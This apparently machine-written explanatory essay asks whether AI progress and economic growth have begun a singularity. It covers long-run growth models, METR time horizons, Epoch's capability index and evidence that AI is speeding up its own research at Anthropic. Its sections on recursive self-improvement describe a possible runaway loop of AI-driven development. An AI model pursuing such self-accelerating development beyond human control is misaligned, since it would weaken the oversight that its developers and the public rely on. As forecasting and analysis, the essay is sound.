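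No smooth curve could predict the plagues and wars in history, so Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used a model in which chance disturbs growth at every moment and each disturbance affects what follows. His equation allows the growth rate to rise with output but doesn't require it to. He fitted the model to the data, then ran it 10,000 times from 10,000 BC and another 10,000 times from 2019. In the runs from 2019, the median year in which output reached infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that including chance would make an infinite outcome merely possible, but it was almost certain in the model.

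Real output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. That is a close fit, but the model had already been fitted to the same data. In a stricter test, Roodman refitted the model to the figures up to a certain date and checked where the next figure fell among its predictions. If the model is right, the actual figures should be spread evenly across the range of predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the model had underestimated the industrial revolution. All four figures since 1990 were low, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history.

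Roodman's smooth curve towards 2047 shows the size of this error. It passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which requires growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019. World output had doubled since 2000, growing about 3.6% a year. Output in 2019 was still within about 10% of the curve, but its growth rate was little more than half what the curve required. The population projections had likewise been wrong about the growth rate before they were wrong about the number of people. If we put 3.6% into the rule for t* and keep the steepness of his curve (b = 0.56), output reaches infinity in about 50 years instead of 28.

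Other data and formulas give other dates. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits hyperbolas to a standard set of historical estimates. The fitted curves reach infinity in about 2044 for population and in 1979 for output. World output had already begun to grow more slowly than its hyperbola around 1950, and its growth has since become roughly exponential.

Roodman does not believe output will become infinite, and he stresses that his range of dates does not account for the possibility that the model has the wrong form. Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a new version of his technical paper, still gives a median date of 2047. He presents it as a challenge to the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. He argues that economic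 theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, and that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest. That instability could speed growth up or reverse it. In an earlier abstract, he notes that an explosion can turn into a collapse if the model includes natural resources that growth can use up.

### Hanson: steps instead of a curve

In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), the economist Robin Hanson interprets much the same history as long periods of hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate, separated by rapid transitions. World output took more than 200,000 years to double in the hunting period, about 900 years in the farming period and well under 20 years in the industrial period.

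Steady growth since the middle of the twentieth century departs from Roodman's smooth curve, but on Hanson's account it is expected in the middle of an industrial period. Hanson's account also implies that this growth gives no information about when the next transition will come, so a person could live through sixty years of it immediately before the fastest transition in history.

Hanson noted that in each period output had grown about a hundred times as fast as in the one before and had increased by a factor of a few hundred. He thought this weakly suggested that a new period might begin within the next century, with output doubling in days. The evidence is weak because the record contains only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which are far too few to establish how often such transitions occur.

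### How much the ancient figures can bear

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the view that growth has accelerated along a smooth curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the figures for early periods are too unreliable to show how growth changed over thousands of years, and that the industrial revolution may have been a distinct event with its own causes rather than the latest part of a long acceleration.

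The sources of the data support his first objection. Kremer's population figures for the years before 200 BC rely on archaeology and anthropology because there were no censuses. Figures for early output are weaker still. *Estimating World GDP* (DeLong 1998) calculates world income per person before 1820 in two ways, one of which assumes a fixed relation between income and population growth. Hanson used DeLong's series, and a curve fitted to such figures partly reflects the assumption used to produce them.

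A small error can also change the result a great deal. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 5 million in 5000 BC, which is growth of 0.0045% a year. If the earlier figure was 2 million, growth was about 0.018% a year, or four times as fast. Kremer replies that random errors make a link between population and growth harder to find, because a population recorded as too small will then seem to grow too quickly. He adds that the historians who compiled most of his figures believed in bursts of growth followed by pauses, so any bias should have worked against his model. This is a fair defence of the general link, but it does less to support the exact shape of the curve, which determines the date.

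The figures are far from smooth. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BC, and it did not grow that fast again until after AD 1000. Those who fit a smooth curve can treat this pause as bad luck, and Roodman observes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. But if the theory allows for a pause of more than a thousand years, it is little help in predicting what will happen by 2047.

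Garfinkel's second objection is harder to settle. Living standards can change suddenly without a sudden change in the process that drives them. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes a single growth model in which incomes hardly rise for thousands of years and then increase dramatically in less than two centuries. But Roodman's own tests show that a model fitted to everything before 1820 does not predict the century that followed. The industrial revolution may have been a break in the underlying process, or the model may have been too simple. The long record doesn't contain enough independent cases to tell which.

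### Whether machines could replace the missing people

The strongest reply to the slowdown accepts that it happened and explains it by the fact that higher output no longer increases population. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a comment by a colleague of Roodman's, points out that if new ideas become harder to find, as they did in chip-making, even steady growth requires more and more researchers. This would explain why growth has not accelerated since about 1880. But if higher output again produced more researchers, growth could return to being superexponential.

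AI could complete the feedback loop between output and research, since a company can copy a program that does research onto as many chips as it can afford. As output grew, companies could buy more chips, and the additional AI researchers would find better technology, which would raise output further. Rising incomes caused parents to have fewer children, but would not give companies a similar reason to buy fewer chips.

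Ord describes a narrower version in which better software replaces population growth. The amount of AI labour equals the available computation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If AI researchers double that efficiency, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers, who then look for the next improvement. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on the returns parameter, that is, on whether research improves software faster than further improvements become harder to find.

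Ord's analysis also includes a limit like the nine months of a pregnancy. He calls the time that one trip around the loop takes the generation time. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If it can't fall below, say, a month, because researchers have to train and test each new system, growth may still be extremely fast, but it won't reach infinity at any finite date. Ord expects a superexponential period to end when the generation time can't get any shorter.

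This reply makes renewed acceleration plausible, but it doesn't support the projected dates. Roodman's 2047 comes from a record in which people did the inventing and took about two decades to grow up. If machines take over, the timing will depend on when they can do all of the research and how quickly companies can build and improve them, and population figures from 5000 BC contain no information about either. The date could be earlier than 2047 or much later, or the feedback loop might never close, for instance because experiments and factories still need human labour.

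Economists' forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published scenarios, which range from about 0.1% of additional growth a year to total growth of 18% a year from 2045. William Nordhaus has proposed tests that use economic data to check whether growth is moving towards the explosive end of that range.

Growth rates have changed enormously before, and this conclusion holds despite nearly all the doubts about the data. Even if Kremer's population figure for 10,000 BC is ten times too high, and only 400,000 people were alive, population grew by about 0.05% a year over the next five thousand years, still only a fortieth of the rate in the 1960s. Somebody who is certain that the world economy will always grow by 2% or 3% a year is therefore relying on about two of the last 120 centuries. That is a reason to take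 the possibility of another large change seriously, but not to expect one in 2026, 2047 or any other particular year.

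## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

On reading 2, the claim that the singularity has begun means that AI capability growth has sped up. This reading depends on tests of AI models, which can show how fast the models are improving. Records of population and output can't show how soon machines will be able to do research.

### One line or two

A test for a change of pace has five steps:

1. Choose a measure whose scale stays the same over the whole period.
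2. If the measure grows by ratios, plot its logarithm.
3. Fix the dates for the comparison before looking at the results.
4. Fit one straight line to all the points, then two lines that meet at a break.
5. Compare the gain in fit, and the difference between the two slopes, with the error bars.

Two trend lines always fit the data at least as well as one, because they can take the same slope. A better fit is therefore evidence that progress has sped up only if the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

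### How METR builds its time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take skilled humans. A team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced it in March and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

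METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes an average of their successful times. (For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.) An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

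where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.8, an invented value, the model succeeds on about 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only about 11 minutes.

The scale can therefore cover very different models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that GPT-2, from 2019, could do tasks that take people about two seconds, while the best model of early 2025 could do tasks that take people 50 minutes. No ordinary benchmark has questions that range widely enough in difficulty to measure both models.

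The tasks behind METR's time horizons are mostly technical, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed had no earlier knowledge of the project. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person does in two hours. Nor does it mean that the model works unaided for two hours. METR also rated how messy its longer tasks were on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2, according to Second Thoughts, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

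### The doubling time depends on the starting date

METR (2026) published new estimates in January after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The table shows the horizon's doubling time for different starting points.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
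| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the 196 days in the third column combine old and new estimates.

The doubling time is shorter the later the window starts, as it would be if progress had accelerated. But the last window covers less than two years, and METR gives no error range for it. Choosing 2024 because the curve steepens there would also break the third rule of the test. The date is partly defensible, because by March 2025 METR's team already suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, and the models released after that were a fair test of the idea.

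The same calculation works for any two models:

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(later horizon / earlier horizon).

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and METR puts its horizon at 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 713 days later with a horizon of 60 minutes, which is 4.1 doublings, or one every 174 days. Claude Opus 4.5 came 273 days after that with a horizon of 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. The growth rate therefore seems to have risen by about half.

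The error bars make this much less certain. METR's 95% interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon could therefore have doubled about every 60 days, if it rose from 32 to 729 minutes, or about every 400 days, if it rose from 106 to 170. The earlier doubling time of 174 days is well inside that range.

This range overstates the uncertainty because it assumes both values are wrong by the maximum amount and in opposite directions. If the two errors were independent, the range would be roughly 70 to 250 days. The horizon estimates also share some errors, since the models attempted many of the same tasks. For example, if METR had overestimated every human time by a third, both horizons would be too long by the same factor and the doubling time would not change.

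Even the narrower range includes 174 days, so data from three models can't establish an acceleration. The middle model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matters most because both doubling times depend on its horizon. If its true horizon was 80 minutes instead of 60, the doubling times become 158 and 137 days, and most of the apparent acceleration disappears.

Doubling AI's time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

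Three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall on the easy stretch, while Claude Opus 4.5 made its gains on the harder one. In that respect, the worked example probably understates the acceleration. But the easy stretch may also have exaggerated the increase in 2024, when the best horizon on METR's older tasks rose from about 9 minutes to about 40.

### Running out of tasks

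METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon only if it has enough tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running short of such tasks. Its January task set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

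Near this ceiling, a model's estimated horizon can fall even when its record improves. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) reports that changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Claude Opus 4.6 also shows why one success rate is not enough. Lewis gives its 50% horizon as 719 minutes, compared with 293 for Claude Opus 4.5 ten weeks earlier. (The 293 differs from January's 320, and METR had corrected a statistical mistake in March.) However, Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the newer model was on or slightly below the existing trend at an 80% success rate. A real jump in ability should usually appear at both rates, so part of the increase at 50% may be noise.

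METR's newest results date from November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

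### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years, because models come close to full marks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines dozens of them into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness, or how sharply scores rise with capability. With α at 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that link their tests. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5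 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares how well one line and two lines fit the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025.

| | One line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year | one constant rate | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| Numbers to estimate | 2 | 4 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC (lower is better) | 50.4 | 47.0 |

AIC and BIC are standard scores that improve with a closer fit and worsen with each additional number the analyst has to estimate. Two lines score better than one on both, by odds of about 13.5 to 1 on AIC and 5.7 to 1 on BIC. The best-fitting break is in April 2024, and the later slope is 1.85 times the earlier one, which Epoch rounds to an acceleration of 90%. Epoch's 90% interval for that ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so a speed-up is likely but its size is uncertain.

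The date of the break is also uncertain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch chose the break by trying 5,000 dates and keeping the one that fit best, which favors two lines over one, and the penalties may not fully correct for this. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process. One of the curves was a hyperbola, the kind von Foerster fitted to population. Epoch ran the test on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

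The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on an exact growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up.

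If Epoch AI is right to fit one straight line to reasoning models and another to ordinary models, neither kind accelerated. The record sped up because reasoning models, which were improving faster, overtook ordinary ones, and after that its slope should stay constant. In data up to September 1, 2026, Epoch found that the record had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for ordinary models. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning model to GPT-5, in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. A runaway would need the slope to keep increasing, and on this index it had not.

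### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Describing a line as straight assumes that each point on the scale represents the same amount of progress. Lewis argues that this isn't true of any existing measure of AI. On a mathematics test, a pupil with six right answers out of ten is probably better than one with four, but not necessarily 50% better. Similarly, benchmarks can show which model is ahead, but not by how much. In the ECI, the distance between two models depends partly on the formula that Epoch chose to connect capability with scores.

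Minutes have a true zero and meaningful multiples, but they lead to odd conclusions as a measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 426 minutes longer than Claude Opus 4.5's, a larger gain than all earlier AI had achieved since the field began. Lewis suggests that the time people take to do a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for them. If so, steady improvement in AI would produce an exponentially growing time horizon. The slope on a logarithmic scale can still be useful, but the steep curve on a linear scale can't show runaway progress.

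He also questions the break in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. The ECI may have begun to give these skills more weight just as models became good at them. METR's measure has a similar change in its mix of tasks. Its shortest tasks come from a different collection than most of the longer ones, and its trend steepens near the point where models moved from one collection to the other. The two measures would then share a distortion instead of confirming each other. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such change, shows no break.

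Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Smoothly stretching the scale can't create a sharp corner in the trend, so his explanation requires a join in the scale at exactly the level models had reached in 2024. However, both measures may have such a join, and the data can't distinguish a sharp corner from a gradual bend. Progress in programming and mathematics probably did speed up, but the evidence that AI progress sped up in general is weaker.

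### Ways to get a false result

**Saturated benchmarks** make progress look slow. If a model scores 97%, its successor can score at most three points higher, however much better it is. METR's ceiling similarly leaves the newest models without a reliable score.

Training AI models in the subjects they are tested on makes progress look fast. Companies have concentrated on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. The three Epoch measures that show acceleration all rely heavily on these subjects.

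**Changing the set of tasks** can alter the trend even if the models stay the same. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Both changes steepened the trend, which is the main reason the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

An analyst who **chooses the starting date after seeing the data** can begin at a low point and find a steep rise. Epoch reduced this problem by testing each curve on data not used to fit it, but didn't remove it, because its analysts had already seen all the results when they designed the test.

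**Tracking only record-breaking models** makes the measured pace of progress depend on how many models companies release. Suppose that all models are equally good and that random error typically moves a score by 2 points. On average, the best score among 5 models will be about 2.3 points too high, and the best among 20 will be about 3.7 points too high. Releasing 20 models instead of 5 would therefore raise the record by about 1.4 points without any progress. Epoch repeated its analysis with only the main numbered releases of three companies and reached the same broad conclusions.

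Public records also leave out models that companies have not released. The AI commentator Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress at Anthropic has recently accelerated, but that this is visible only when its unreleased models are included.

### Did the pace change again in 2026?

Todd asked in spring 2026 whether a second acceleration had begun, after Anthropic had announced three stronger models within a few months. Mythos, the last of the three, represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but outside estimates put it on the existing trend of Epoch's index. Anthropic's earlier models had scored below the record, so Mythos could be a large advance for the company even if the field had not sped up.

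Todd considered four explanations for the jump: chance or catching up, an unusually large increase in computing power for training, a general skill at long tasks that would keep growing, and AI that was already speeding up its developers' work. He thought the first two were the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model, and a company can't repeat such an increase every few months.

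Todd also looked at the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But growth in combined revenue can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate. If one company's revenue starts at 10 and triples every year, and another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year, their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, so its annual growth rises from 3.6-fold to 4.8-fold and 6.7-fold. Todd thought OpenAI and Anthropic might fit this pattern. He considered the rental price of AI chips another possible sign of acceleration, since it had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year, but this could have been a blip.

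He proposed checking whether the next big releases were above trend on the ECI. Epoch's later data include two new records from that spring, GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. They were 1.6 and 0.5 points above the line, well within the normal scatter, and no model beat them before mid-August. Epoch's index therefore gives little sign of a second acceleration by that date. Anthropic's index does, since METR estimated in November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

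### Comparing forecasts with results

Reading 5, that events have become unpredictable, needs a different test, which is whether informed forecasters do much worse than they used to.

Forecasters have missed some advances. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The average estimate was 8.6% among experts and 2.3% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. One bad miss doesn't show that forecasts have become worse, and both groups erred by expecting too little progress, which better forecasters could correct.

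Whether simple extrapolation predicted Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon depends on which set of METR's tasks we use. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 60 minutes, a doubling every seven months gives a forecast of about 146 minutes by the release of Opus 4.5. METR estimated 320 minutes, and even the bottom of its interval, 170, was above the forecast. On METR's older tasks, the same rule gives 136 minutes, which is inside METR's interval for those tasks, 110 to 1,268.

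Epoch's faster trend, fitted to data up to the end of 2025, was more accurate. At its rate of 15.5 points a year, the ECI record should have risen by 7.6 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December and Claude Fable 5 in June, and it rose by 7.4. The same rate implied a gain of 10.4 points by mid-August, but the record had not moved since June. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of cheap ways to expand reinforcement learning. The two-month pause is too short to confirm that prediction.

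Other forecasts have been too low or too high. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's later estimate for Anthropic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, finds that extrapolations of METR's chart and the scenario *AI 2027* were far too high for practical research. Naam compares these forecasts with data from inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. The comparison covers only a few months, and real projects are messier than METR's tasks, so each trend could be accurate for its own kind of work.

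None of these cases shows that forecasting has broken down, because none compares today's errors with the errors people made on similar questions ten years ago. Epoch forecasts that if its steady trend continues, a model that sets a new record at the end of 2026 will score about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. A score of 180 would be evidence of a new acceleration, and a long series of results outside such intervals would be evidence for reading 5.

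## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A capability index can rise faster because companies hire more people, buy more chips or use AI in their research. Only the use of AI in research could support reading 3 of the claim that the singularity has begun, which is that AI speeds up its own development enough to sustain the acceleration.

### When the loop sustains itself

If AI did all the research on AI software using a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency would have the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers. But the next improvement is usually harder to find.

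The returns parameter, r, shows which of these two effects is larger. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. One more doubling of efficiency therefore requires multiplying all past effort by 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. Twice as many researchers share that effort, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

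2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r).

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much effort as the last, so twice as many researchers complete it in 11% less time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much effort as the last, so twice as many researchers need 35% more time. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
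|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | 174 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 8 months | 4 months | 6 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months | 2 weeks | 3 years |

In theory, the loop keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. When r is close to 1, the early stages of both cases look almost the same. At r = 1.2, for example, someone who had seen only the first two doublings would have to distinguish a doubling time of 11 months from one of 12.

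A loop in which AI speeds up its own development need not die out just because research productivity falls, as it has for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times. That gives an r of roughly 5, meaning about five doublings in transistor counts for each doubling of researchers. The chips were not doing the research, so their improvement did not lead to runaway growth.

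The formula also leaves out the chips that companies keep buying, which can sustain progress even if r is below 1. It also ignores that people still do much of the research, so doubling the efficiency of AI less than doubles the total research effort. Until AI does nearly all the work, an r slightly above 1 is not enough for a runaway.

### Estimates of r, and the shortage of experiments

Researchers can estimate r from past data by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled by the number of times cumulative effort doubled. Epoch AI's researchers have done this for several kinds of software, finding about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each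 doubling of efficiency takes 2.8 times as long as the last, while at 3.6 it takes 0.6 times as long. The published estimates are therefore compatible both with a loop in which progress keeps slowing and with one in which it keeps accelerating.

They may also be too high for this purpose. In the past, the number of researchers and the amount of computing power grew together. If some of the gains came from having more chips for experiments, crediting all the gains to researchers would overestimate what extra researchers could achieve alone.

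This is the start of the compute-bottleneck objection, which Ege Erdil and others have made. AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A million tireless AI researchers who share today's chips might spend most of their time in a queue. Economists often describe such cases with a formula like

speed = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where both inputs start at 1 and ρ shows how well one can replace the other. The more negative ρ is, the worse the replacement. The equal weights are an assumption made for simplicity. If the number of chips stays fixed and the number of researchers grows without limit, research can become at most twice as fast when ρ is −1, four times as fast when it is −0.5 and 32 times as fast when it is −0.2.

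Davidson has replied that values of ρ from ordinary industries may not apply to AI research. A large AI workforce could choose its experiments more carefully, write better code for them and learn more from small ones. Better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This reply is good for small experiments but weaker for tests at the scale of the largest models, because companies tend to use any freed computing power to train bigger models.

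In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing power at four AI companies to test whether researchers can replace computing power. In their main analysis, they found that researchers could do so easily. When they accounted for the growing size of the largest models, they found that researchers could hardly replace it. There are too few data to decide between these results, so what is happening inside the companies now matters a great deal.

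### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR examined Anthropic from August 12 to October 29.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training had become, and figures on staff, computing power and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR takes no payment for such work, according to the news site KSL, but the companies it evaluates give it access to their models.

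METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to an online summary, hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. As with Epoch's index, the speed-up is the ratio of the slopes of two fitted lines.

METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between the two estimates to these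 newer models.

Most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This wider range is a judgment that includes doubts about the index itself, although some accounts present it as a confidence interval. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical error.

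The index may overstate or understate the acceleration. It uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may have improved less at other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become.

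METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that limits on algorithms, data or computing power for training and experiments would stop progress in the next twelve months. This is directly relevant to the compute-bottleneck objection, but METR has little confidence in the finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. The finding also addresses only whether progress can continue, which is a lower standard than whether it can keep accelerating.

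Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could only disclose that the redactions existed and that its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that people therefore have to trust its judgment more than they should.

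Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it may soon double its pace of progress. McCandlish's concern about helping other companies go faster is plausible if AI research is speeding up, but it is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

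METR's judgment deserves extra weight because the private evidence moved most of its team away from their earlier view. The team had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, since improvements get harder to find and past progress depended on more computing power.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic kept using more compute, but the amount didn't grow faster than before, so it can't explain why progress sped up. Compute may still have contributed a lot to progress.

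METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae. The 80% applies only to the extra speed. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the extra is 0.9, and AI supplies 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.9 − 0.72, or about 1.18, so AI multiplies the rate by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The table repeats the calculation with other figures.

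| Total speed-up | AI's share of the extra speed | Rate without the extra help from AI | AI's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 3.0 | 80% | 1.40 | 2.1 |

These multipliers are rough. The 80% describes October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over the year before, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's programmers were already using Claude before October 2025, so the old rate of 1 included some help from AI, and the multiplier relative to a company with no AI would be somewhat higher.

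The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. In Naam's summary, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though Imas and Garicano leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding doesn't rule this out, because it excluded only training compute, and money also buys staff, data and chips for experiments. METR saw figures on several of these inputs and still favoured AI as the main cause, but the public can't see how it weighed them.

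Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. That fits Epoch's index but fits less well with METR's account of the unreleased models, which made the acceleration look larger.

### Twelvefold productivity and eightfold code

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR measured. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

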